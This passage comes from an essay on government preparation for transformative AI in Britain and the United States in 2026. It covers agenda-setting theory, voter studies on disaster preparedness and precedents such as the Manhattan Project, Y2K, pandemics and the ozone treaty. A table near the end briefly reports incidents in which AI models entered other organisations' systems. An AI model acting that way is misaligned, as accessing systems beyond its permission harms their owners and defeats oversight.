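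Belief explains much less of what came later. Protests from industry and allies preceded the end of the Diffusion Rule, and a summit and lobbying preceded the H200 sales. The government closed the gap in remote access eighteen months after Beall's warning, and only after a scandal and pressure from Congress. It tightened some other controls more quietly. In May 2026, it confirmed that they also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Controls have become stricter overall since 2022, but the reversals are too large for a government that thought transformative AI was only a few years away.

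In Britain, the desire for economic growth explains nearly all of the talk of an AI race and most of the spending. Some American officials seem to be racing because they expect AGI soon, but they have had to share control of policy with colleagues who wanted a trade deal and with a company that wanted to sell chips.

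## How do living costs, wars and elections compete for a government's attention?

A government can believe a warning about AI and still be too busy to act on it. In 2026 Britain had an energy crisis, a tighter budget and a change of prime minister, while the United States fought a war in Iran and held congressional elections. If these pressures took attention away from AI, AI policy should have stalled when they were worst and advanced when they eased. Whether it did depends partly on how any issue gets a leader's attention.

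### How a problem reaches the top

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials take up some subjects and not others. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and concluded that three things must coincide. Officials must see a condition as a problem for government to solve, perhaps because of a worsening statistic or a "focusing event" such as a plane crash. Specialists must have a workable proposal ready, which they may have spent years refining. And the politics must be favourable, as they sometimes are after an election or a change of minister. Kingdon called such moments policy windows and found that most close quickly.

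By the end of November 2026, AISI's letter and the autumn's incidents had made loss of control look like a problem for government, and Andy Burnham, as a new prime minister, could set new priorities. Proposals for dealing with the problem were less ready, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will do what people want. If the chance to act passes because specialists had no plan to offer, outsiders may wrongly conclude that ministers never believed the warning.

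Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would like AI to make the United States and China set aside their quarrels, as an alien invasion would in a film. He told Reuters that no government had gone nearly deep enough into the subject, and that he had raised his concerns with President Trump and his team, according to The Straits Times' *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026). But AI improves gradually, whereas a film invasion starts on a particular day and is visible to everyone, so a prime minister may never be forced to put AI ahead of everything else.

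In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why governments neglect an issue for decades and then change course abruptly. They describe how a small circle of officials, companies and specialists usually runs each area of policy with little interference, which lets government as a whole handle hundreds of issues at once. A president or cabinet can handle only a few, so most policies change slowly until an issue moves beyond its circle and gets their attention. A great deal may then change in a year or two. One of their main examples is American nuclear power. Its promoters presented it for years as cheap and clean, until opponents persuaded the public that it was dangerous and took the argument to courts and committees that the industry did not control.

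They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, and AI policy has followed it so far. A small group of testers, advisers and company staff handled the risks of frontier AI until autumn 2026, when the president and the prime minister both took up the subject. The theory is less useful for prediction, because it fits many histories in hindsight and gives no estimate of how long a period of neglect will last.

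### What voters reward

Elected leaders also have to consider whether voters will reward them for what they do. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for natural disasters or only for helping afterwards. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. For each county they combined the election result, the damage from every recorded event that cost at least $50,000, and federal spending over the three years before the vote. The spending covered relief, including payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families, and preparedness, including flood defences, firefighter training and plans for earthquakes and hurricanes.

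Some counties always suffer more floods, and some always vote Republican. To avoid confusing such differences with the effect of spending, Healy and Malhotra looked at changes within each county over time and allowed for national swings at each election. In simplified form, one of their main estimates is:

incumbent party's vote share (%) = county and year effects + 0.94 × its previous share − 0.06 × damage + 0.45 × relief − 0.14 × preparedness

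Damage, relief spending and preparedness spending are each measured as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person. Relief has a highly significant estimated effect on votes for the president's party, while the effects of damage and preparedness are statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the government raises relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gains about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief.

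Federal spending moved in the direction these rewards would encourage. Relief spending rose from $5 a person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending meanwhile fell from 28 cents to 5 cents for every dollar of relief, even counting large new grants to fire departments after the attacks of September 2001. Counties that had voted for the president's party also received more relief spending, but no more preparedness spending.

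Healy and Malhotra then estimated what this imbalance cost. Spending 1% more on preparedness, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next four-year election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in that cycle. A levee also protects people in later cycles, but they assumed that it loses 6% of its value a year and that the money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere. On those assumptions, the savings add up to about $15 for every dollar spent.

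Writers often repeat the $15 figure without its uncertainty. The statistical error in the 0.105% estimate alone gives a 95% range of about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it rejected might save less. But even saving $3 for each dollar spent is an excellent return, and voters gave presidents no reason to seek it.

Voters responded to who received the money. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not collective relief, such as clearing debris, and only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. Forgetting doesn't fully explain why preparedness spending won no votes, because relief spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Later presidents don't seem to be taking the credit either, because preparedness projects that began and ended within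 one term also won no votes.

Any benefit from preparing for advanced AI is also collective. Testing a model gives no voter money, unlike the October Budget's energy payment. A chancellor who wanted only votes would choose the payment, whatever the chance of AGI by 2030. The comparison is limited because British voters may behave differently and there is no record of past AI disasters for calculating the return on preparation.

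### Do voters want prevention?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but they inferred this from how counties voted. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly what they wanted, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. When respondents to the first survey had to choose, 69% prioritized prevention and 20% relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

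Respondents then judged imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

Favouring an imaginary governor has no consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American state legislatures put 11 measures solely about disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. One more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%, so prevention is about as popular as other things legislatures ask voters to fund. That is hard to reconcile with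 the idea that the public cares only about relief.

The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done. Outside a survey, voters see news coverage of flood relief but rarely of a levee that held. Healy and Malhotra had found a hint of this themselves. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the president's party did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties may explain the gap.

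Politicians may also misread the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment on state legislators and the public, found that people were equally interested in preparedness and relief, and that both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. It blames legislators for not using that support. Nicholas Short, who worked on the study with Gilens and Mendelberg, has told officials who expect voters to punish them for such spending, "you are wrong". In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short adds three conditions: the money must not be wasted, both parties must support the project, and officials must explain why it is needed.

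This research offers some encouragement to a minister who wants to prepare for AI, but one part of the remedy will be harder to use. The legislators study found that information about past losses can build support for preparedness, without people having to judge a forecast. A state governor can show voters photographs of the last flood. Ministers had little comparable to show for AI until 2026, and even that autumn's cyberattacks are a poor guide to what a self-improving system might do.

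### The emergencies of 2026

The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February. Public attention moved quickly to the war and then away from it. In Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026), published on 20 April, 31% of American voters named Iran, foreign policy or war as the most important issue, ahead of the economy. Two months later the figure was 15%, and the economy was back in first place at 34% (Napolitan News Service, 2026).

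British opinion shifted in a similar way. Ipsos' *Issues Index November 2025* (2025) found that half of adults named immigration among the most important issues facing the country, while defence and foreign affairs did not make the top ten. Ipsos' *Issues Index April 2026* (2026) shows that immigration had fallen to 32% by April, while prices had risen from 22% to 30% and defence and foreign affairs had reached 25%. Ipsos' *Issues Index July 2026* (2026) shows that immigration had recovered to 43% by July and was again far ahead. A war can therefore draw attention away from even the public's leading concern, at least for a few months.

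The conflict's economic damage outlasted the news coverage. Fossil-fuel prices rose 83% in the year to September 2026, according to OBR figures reported by Carbon Brief, a climate news site, on Budget day. Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) reported that the conflict cut the government's margin against its main fiscal rule by more than £8 billion, to £15 billion. The OBR also expected average earnings to fall in real terms in 2027, and spending on health-related benefits to grow by more than half, to £70 billion, by 2031–32, according to City AM.

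Britain also changed prime minister in July. A new leader has to appoint ministers, learn the job and prepare a first Budget, which leaves less time for long-term planning. But a new leader can drop old priorities, and Kingdon listed a change of administration among the events that open policy windows. By September Burnham was promising to put AI "centre stage" at the G20, so on balance the change seems to have helped AI reach the top of government.

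The United States held congressional elections on 3 November. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) reported that Democrats were projected to gain seven Senate seats and control of the chamber. ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026) reported that about three-quarters of voters described the economy as "not good" or "poor". Candidates therefore had good reason to campaign on petrol and grocery prices.

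### Where AI ranks

Polls about important issues differ in how many issues people can choose. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's official statistics body, lets people choose many, so its percentages are very high. In April, 90% of adults in Great Britain said the cost of living was important and 63% said international conflict was, up from 50% in February, according to ONS (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the American elections called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

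Congressional staff also expected AI to matter little to voters. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior aides picked the three issues they thought would matter most in the elections, and only 6% included AI or data centres.

| Poll | Living costs or the economy | War, defence or foreign policy | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, British adults, July 2026 | Economy 30%, prices 22% | 18% | Not in the top eleven, so at most 11% |
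| Napolitan News Service, US voters, June 2026 | Economy 34% | 15% | Not in the top two, so at most 15% |
| PBS News, US voters, November 2026 | Economy about 40% | Not in the top two | Not in the top two |
| Punchbowl News, congressional aides, spring 2026 | Living costs 93%, economy 74% | 23% | 6%, including data centres |

The aides' 6% is a guess about voters, and officials often misjudge what voters want. It may still matter more than the true figure, because senior aides help decide how members of Congress spend their time. AI also ranked low by other measures. An AP-NORC survey just before the elections put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities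 in Gallup's polling. The LessWrong search of public statements by members of Congress found only about 20 of 535 who seemed to take AGI seriously.

Most Americans told other pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and large majorities in Britain wanted a regulator, so these results do not show that people are relaxed about AI. People can hold these views firmly and still name the electricity bill when asked for the most important problem. Politicians respond more to the electricity bill because people are more likely to change their vote over it.

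### Did the other crises push AI out?

Polls offer little evidence that the war displaced AI as a public concern, because AI was not a leading concern before the war. It was not among the ten leading issues in the Ipsos poll in November 2025, three months before the strikes on Iran. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* lists poor government, immigration, the economy and inflation as the leading concerns in the United States just before the war.

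The timing of British policy doesn't fit the claim either. Labour's promised law on the most powerful models had stalled by September 2025, more than five months before the war and the energy shock. AI policy moved fastest in the autumn of 2026, when leaders should have been most distracted. Energy prices were high and the Treasury had lost a third of its margin, yet the government increased AISI's funding by half and Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI. In Washington, the companies signed the White House Accord five weeks before the elections.

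AI incidents also became more frequent that autumn, which makes the comparison less reliable. Without a war and a fall in living standards, governments might have responded to the incidents with more than voluntary promises. But Narayan, the British AI minister, did not blame a crowded timetable when he rejected a ban on superintelligence.

These pressures are more likely to compete for a government's money than for its time. Carbon Brief reported that, to pay for defence, Healey cut £1 billion from a home insulation programme, which may lose up to another £4.7 billion, and £700 million from hydrogen and carbon capture. The war therefore took money from preparation for climate change, another long-term danger, but not from AI. The hydrogen and carbon capture cut alone is about the size of the whole October AI package, which was new spending. Public concern was not enough to protect the climate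 budget, even though climate change matters to far more voters than AI does. In the autumn, 62% of women told ONS (2026) that climate change and the environment were an important issue.

Baumgartner and Jones suggest a narrower version of the crowding-out claim that fits the record better. Specialists can carry on with their own work during a war. In 2026, AISI tested models, officials set up a biosecurity laboratory and the US Commerce Department wrote rules on chips. But to pass a law that lets a regulator stop a company's training run, a prime minister or congressional leaders must spend months on it and quarrel with powerful firms. Neither Britain nor the US passed such a law. On this view, a government can still prepare for AI during other crises, but only through measures that take little of its leaders' time. Disbelief and lobbying would also lead to a shortage of strong laws, so we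 can't tell from this pattern which explanation matters most.

Some critics think AI already takes too much attention from more urgent problems. In September, Joanna Bryson, who researches AI ethics, wrote in *AI will not "launch" again* (Bryson, 2026) that AI would not "launch" within six months, but that there would be an American election whose result might be stolen. Bryson also pointed to the continuing war in Ukraine and to extreme inequality, which the post says makes companies hard to regulate. Bryson was angry, too, that Britain was paying what the post calls "tech industry lobbyists" £100 million a year through AISI. That figure was too high, since AISI's settlement then averaged £60 million a year.

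A government rarely has to choose between dealing with a threat to this year's election and a forecast for 2030, though Bryson is right that the election should come first if it must. The people who test models for AISI could not have guarded polling stations or sent weapons to Ukraine, so moving them would have gained very little. These problems compete only for the attention of the few people who have to decide everything. For them, Bryson's order of priorities is reasonable for the next six months, but less reasonable if they use it every six months, because there will always be another election.

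### When AI becomes one of the other issues

If voters come to see AI as part of living costs and security, it does not have to compete with them for attention. Electricity is the clearest case. In a separate poll cited by EconoTimes, 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. A politician who would never give a speech on recursive self-improvement may be happy to give one on who pays for a data centre's power lines. Healey's Budget took a similar approach, setting environmental conditions for new data centres, though it left operators free to propose burning fossil fuels on site.

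Jobs could have a similar effect. In the autumn, 63% of British adults aged 16 to 29 told the ONS that employment was an important issue, and 94% said the same of the cost of living. If young people blame AI when they can't find work, parties will have an incentive to compete over AI. Young people may blame it unfairly, since higher energy prices also discourage hiring.

Cyberattacks connect AI to both security and household income, as the attack on Britain's benefits department did. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,623 US citizens between 20 and 23 November about an air traffic control failure, including whether a cyberattack had caused it. The poll also covered the war in Iran and whether AI was advancing too quickly.

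AI is most likely to rise in the polls through higher electricity bills, cyberattacks or job losses, and governments would then respond to those problems. Cheaper electricity, stronger passwords and retraining would all be useful, but none would help anyone control a system more capable than its makers. A government could therefore spend much more on "AI" and be hardly better prepared for AGI. In Kingdon's account, specialists often use a policy window that opened for one reason to pass a proposal written for another, so a cyberattack could still lead to a law on testing frontier models if someone had already drafted it.

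### What officials can do while nobody is watching

Low public interest can also make action easier. Officials imposed the first American chip controls before most voters had used a chatbot, and Congress put its committee on AGI into a long defence act with little public argument. A minister who acts on an obscure subject doesn't have to win an election over it. Neither American party has claimed AI as its issue, judging by a Pew Research Center finding that 51% of adults agree with neither party's policies on it. Either party could adopt a new position without seeming to give in to the other.

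Companies also benefit when voters look elsewhere. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in several rich countries. He found that managers usually got what they wanted when the public took little interest, because they knew the subject best and had easy access to ministers. They did worse once the rules became a public controversy. AI companies have the same advantages to an unusual degree, because their chief executives personally brief prime ministers and they hold much of the technical evidence.

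In 2026, American officials quietly confirmed that chip controls cover Chinese subsidiaries abroad, and Nvidia's lobbying helped to open the Chinese market to its H200 chips. Few voters could have described either decision. Most of the public favours slower development or more regulation when asked, so wider attention would probably have pushed governments towards stricter rules. The elections' focus on grocery prices therefore probably helped the companies that preferred voluntary rules.

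## Have governments prepared for other forecast dangers in time?

Voters seldom reward preparation, but governments have sometimes spent heavily to guard against harms that nobody had yet suffered. Their responses to four forecasts differed widely in speed, cost and success.

| Danger | Warning | Serious action | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A German atomic bomb | August 1939 | December 1942 | About $2.2 billion | The United States built a bomb by 1945; Germany never came close |
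| The year 2000 computer fault | Programmers knew by the 1980s | 1996 to 1998 | About $100 billion in the US | Minor failures, and a dispute about why |
| A pandemic in Britain | SARS in 2003, Exercise Cygnus in 2016 | March 2020, after the virus arrived | £560 million on flu drugs beforehand, about £376 billion on the response | More than 230,000 deaths |
| Loss of the ozone layer | June 1974 | 1978 in the US, 1987 worldwide | $21 billion in projected US costs | Scientists expect recovery by about 2066 |

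### The atomic bomb

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), dated 2 August, Einstein wrote that uranium might become "a new and important source of energy in the immediate future". He drafted the letter with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist. According to an official American history by Gosling (2010), *The Manhattan Project*, they thought extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and believed Germany was supporting the research. Many leading physicists had been sceptical. Ernest Rutherford called hopes of harnessing the atom "moonshine" in 1933, and Enrico Fermi, whose experiments Einstein cited, still saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

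The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt on 11 October. The president was noncommittal that day but changed his mind over breakfast the next morning, and a committee on uranium met within ten days. Scientists who had approached the armed forces earlier had received no funding, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that the first grant, reported in February 1940, was $6,000 from the Army and Navy for materials.

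War had broken out in Europe, and Roosevelt did not receive Einstein's letter until mid-October, according to an editor's note to the letter. Szilard and his colleagues had wrongly read his silence that autumn as a sign that he did not take the threat seriously. Some of the people who now take governments' inaction on AI as a sign of disbelief may be making the same mistake.

Roosevelt increased his commitment in stages. In the spring and summer of 1941, American reviewers could not promise a bomb before 1945, but British scientists reported that ten kilograms of purified uranium might be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in about two years. That October, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime science, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without his permission. On 28 December 1942, a year after the attack on Pearl Harbor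 and 41 months after the letter, he approved $500 million, about 83,000 times the first grant.

Officials still did not know which method would work, so they paid for several. On 1 December 1942, a day before Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, the project's head, General Leslie Groves, told the chemical company DuPont to begin design and construction.

The programme was fast enough to affect the war, but the forecast behind it was partly wrong. Gosling recounts that German scientists made little progress towards a bomb during the war, and that the Allies did not learn this until 1944. The Americans prepared for a German bomb by building their own, so this is a better precedent for racing to build AGI than for protecting people from it.

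### The year 2000

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In 1992 an American school system invited a 104-year-old woman to join an infant class because her records gave her year of birth as "88". The lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) recounts this and several costlier failures.

Most governments started late on the Year 2000 computer problem, even though everyone knew the deadline. A British survey in May 1995 found that 70% of computer managers fully understood the problem but only 15% of senior managers did. President Clinton created a council to coordinate the American response in February 1998, less than two years before the deadline. A year later, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999) that leadership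 at the highest levels was lacking and that emergency plans were still drafts. In a covering letter, the committee admitted that it could not predict what would happen, because "The data simply does not exist."

Governments and companies then spent a great deal. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. British ministers told Parliament they had spent about £380 million on central government systems and £16 million on publicity. When the date came, hundreds of systems failed around the world, but engineers fixed most quickly and none caused serious disruption.

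The people who prepared computers for the year 2000 thought the small number of failures proved the value of their work. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and that 35% needed fixing. Thomas describes a 1997 test in which Chrysler set a car plant's clocks to the last day of 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. According to a column reprinted in the Gulf Times, one hospital computer did fail in January 2000, and staff then wrongly told women at high risk that they needed no further tests.

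The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) that most of the money was wasted. He points out that countries, schools and small businesses that had done very little also had few problems. Italy's official body on the fault first met in February 1999, and Italy was unharmed. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have repaired systems as they failed and checked in advance only those that had to run without interruption. The Senate committee's figures support part of his case. Experts had expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but analysis of tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

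UK ministers replied in Parliament that late starters had benefited from work done in countries like Britain. The Senate committee added that many organisations abroad had turned their clocks back, which only postponed the problem. The head of New Zealand's programme told Barton of the *New Zealand Herald* that critics were drawing conclusions from countries that depended less on technology, such as Russia and Vietnam. Quiggin finds that argument implausible for Italy, and asks why Australia should not have copied the late starters if they did so well.

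Quiggin also argues that the lack of critical failures during 1999 should have reassured everyone, since consultants expected 35% of all failures to happen that year. That lack is good evidence against a general collapse but poor evidence against a few disasters. If ten independent critical failures were going to happen, the chance that none would occur in 1999 was about 1% (0.65^10). With only three, the chance was 27%.

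Thomas and Quiggin both had reputations to protect, since Thomas had led international work on the fault for the accounting firm Deloitte and Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger in 1999. Quiggin is probably right that organisations checked far too many trivial devices, and Thomas is right that some important systems would have failed. Quiggin wrote in *Y2K*, 25 years after the event, that nobody had ever carried out a serious evaluation.

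Quiggin thinks officials overprepared to avoid blame. A manager who advised waiting would be blamed for any failure, while one who checked everything could claim credit if nothing happened. The date helped create this incentive because most of the managers would still be in their jobs when it arrived.

### Pandemics before Covid-19

British officials ranked pandemic influenza near the top of their national risk register from its first edition in 2008, and they prepared for it. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported in 2013 that the health department had spent £560 million on two antiviral drugs. In the 2017 register, officials estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people, but that another emerging infection might kill only up to 100.

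In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and made 22 recommendations. Officials had completed eight of them by June 2020. A smaller exercise earlier in 2016 had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which, like Covid-19, is caused by a coronavirus. Its participants had suggested learning from South Korea.

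In July 2024 Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report that the belief in Britain's readiness for a pandemic had been "dangerously mistaken". In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index had ranked Britain second of 195 countries, behind the United States. Ministers and officials had planned for the wrong pandemic, relied on a 2011 strategy that nobody had updated, and divided responsibility among too many bodies. Some of the preparation stopped in 2018 and 2019 because the government moved staff to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union, which, unlike a pandemic, had a set date.

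Some of the work was used. After Cygnus, officials had drafted a bill of emergency powers for an influenza pandemic, and in March 2020 Parliament passed a law based on it within a week. The National Audit Office later estimated that the government's Covid-19 measures would cost about £376 billion, more than 600 times what the health department had spent on flu drugs. Better preparation would have avoided only part of that cost, since even well-prepared countries had to support people who could not work.

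South Korea ranked only ninth in the index but did much better in the first year of the pandemic. An outbreak of MERS in 2015 had killed 38 people there and embarrassed the government. Officials then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and they strengthened contact tracing. By the end of 2020, South Korea had recorded about 900 deaths from Covid-19, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain. Geography and border controls also helped South Korea, but the MERS outbreak had led its officials to fix weaknesses that British officials had recorded but not fixed.

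### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. They argued that the chlorine would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs. Even so, the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

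Progress then slowed, partly because the forecasts became less alarming. In 1979 America's National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16% of ozone would eventually be lost. It lowered that estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

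The discovery of the ozone hole probably increased public pressure for the treaty, but it may have mattered less in the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because scientists had not yet established its cause. Two weeks after the signing, researchers announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. Governments had agreed to a costly treaty while an important part of the science was still uncertain.

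They could also see that the treaty's benefits would far exceed its costs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates, in 1985 dollars, that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought it $1,373 billion in benefits, so it had good reason to act even if other countries cheated.

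### What separated early action from late

The year 2000 computer bug had a fixed date, which made officials act, but they waited until late in the 1990s. Quiggin argues that by then the cheapest way of dealing with it was no longer available. The other three dangers had no fixed date, and governments acted before the harm in two of them. A deadline may also lead governments to move staff away from dangers that don't have one, as the UK did when it moved staff from pandemic planning to Brexit.

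A cheap remedy isn't enough either. Officials did not complete the Cygnus recommendations, although doing so would have cost very little compared with a pandemic. Roosevelt approved $500 million for a bomb without knowing whether it would work. It seems to matter more that officials know what to buy. Manufacturers already had other ways to make spray cans work, and programmers knew how to correct a date. British planners had a remedy for influenza, which may have made them too comfortable about everything else.

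In all three cases where governments acted in time, a person or group was clearly in charge when work became serious. The American uranium programme moved slowly under an informal committee and faster once Bush, who reported directly to the president, took charge. The British review of the year 2000 programme credits a committee of ministers and a small central team. Hallett found no equivalent for pandemics. But leaders may put someone in charge because they already take a danger seriously, in which case the appointment is partly a result of their concern.

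Having a rival helped the scientists who wanted to build a bomb, and it would have made preventing one harder. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in AGI produces the same pressure, because states and companies that think it is coming will race to get there first. If enough of them race, their belief may help bring AGI about.

A recent disaster seems to have helped South Korea prepare, but governments have also prepared without one. The United States restricted spray cans seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and governments worked on the year 2000 computer problem without having first suffered a major computer failure. A mild disaster may even hinder preparation. The 2009 influenza pandemic killed fewer than 500 people in Britain, and critics afterwards accused the government of overreacting.

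### Which of these AI has

| Factor | Position of AI at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed date | None; informed forecasts differ by more than twenty years |
| Cheap remedy | Partly: testing is cheap, but nobody knows how to guarantee control of a much more capable system |
| Clear owner | Partly: Britain has a new cabinet committee, and the American task force has no statutory authority |
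| Rival | Yes, between the United States and China and between companies |
| Recent disaster | Only smaller incidents, such as models that entered other organisations' systems |

AI thus has the one factor that sped up the building of a dangerous technology, but only part of what helped governments guard against a danger. This fits the record so far, as governments have spent more readily on computing than on control. AI also lacks what made the ozone treaty attractive to the United States. No government has published an estimate showing that it would gain by slowing its own AI companies while others carried on, and many officials believe their country would lose by doing so.

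These earlier responses give a rough idea of how long one to AI might take. If Burnham's evidence to MPs on 30 November was Britain's equivalent of Einstein's letter, a government that moved at Roosevelt's pace would have a full programme by the end of April 2030. At the pace of the ozone treaty, which took just over 13 years, it would have one in early 2040. But whether Britain looks prompt or late depends on the starting date, and an observer could reasonably count from May 2023, when the heads of three AI companies warned Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. Roosevelt's 41 months would then have ended in October 2026, when John Healey gave AISI another £120 million.

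### The forecasts that failed

Four cases can't test five factors properly. Even if each factor were either present or absent, there would be 32 possible combinations, and someone who already had a favourite explanation could find cases to support it. A writer who wanted to show that governments always act too late could replace the ozone layer with climate change. Quiggin notes that decades of climate research have not moved governments to vigorous action, while they spent heavily on the year 2000 fault with almost no serious research into its costs.

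In hindsight, people also tend to remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, which makes past officials who ignored a warning look more foolish than they were. Successful prevention distorts the record in the other direction, because a danger that officials averted can look like a false alarm.

Long-range technology forecasts have often been badly wrong. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1909, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have made similar errors. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such extrapolations, expected internet use to level off at around 72% of people, but about 92% of Americans now use it. In AI, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able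 to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave British funders such a gloomy assessment of AI that they cut their support for it.

Governments that act on a mistaken forecast can do serious harm. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Similar fears spread widely. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh shows how a missile scientist's population projections helped persuade China's leaders to limit most couples to one child. Officials enforced the policy for 35 years, in many cases through forced abortions and sterilisations.

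The closest American example began in February 1976, when a soldier in New Jersey died of a strain of influenza that scientists thought resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people before the government stopped in December. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it.

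Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They criticised officials for deciding together whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it, when the government could have made the doses, stored them and waited to see whether the disease spread. They did not blame officials for taking a small probability seriously.

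## What should a government do when it cannot know how soon?

A government that doesn't know when AGI will arrive can often acquire the means to act before it decides whether to use them. American officials treated these as a single decision when they responded to swine flu. The government still has to judge how much preparation is worthwhile, and some preparations take so long that it must begin them on weak evidence.

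### Too early or too late

Sarma and colleagues compare the mistakes of preparing too late and preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives only in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid for testers and monitoring sooner than it had to, but it can use both in the meantime.

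Some early actions, such as testing and monitoring, do little harm, but badly designed rules can do a lot. Start-ups may struggle with paperwork that large companies handle easily, researchers may give up open projects, and hospitals may lose AI tools that would have protected them from hackers. Officials may give these harms too little weight because nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can use a small chance of catastrophe to defend almost any precaution.

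The International AI Safety Report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them no time to respond. More research would help, but companies release new models before scientists have finished studying the old ones.

### A sum for a finance ministry

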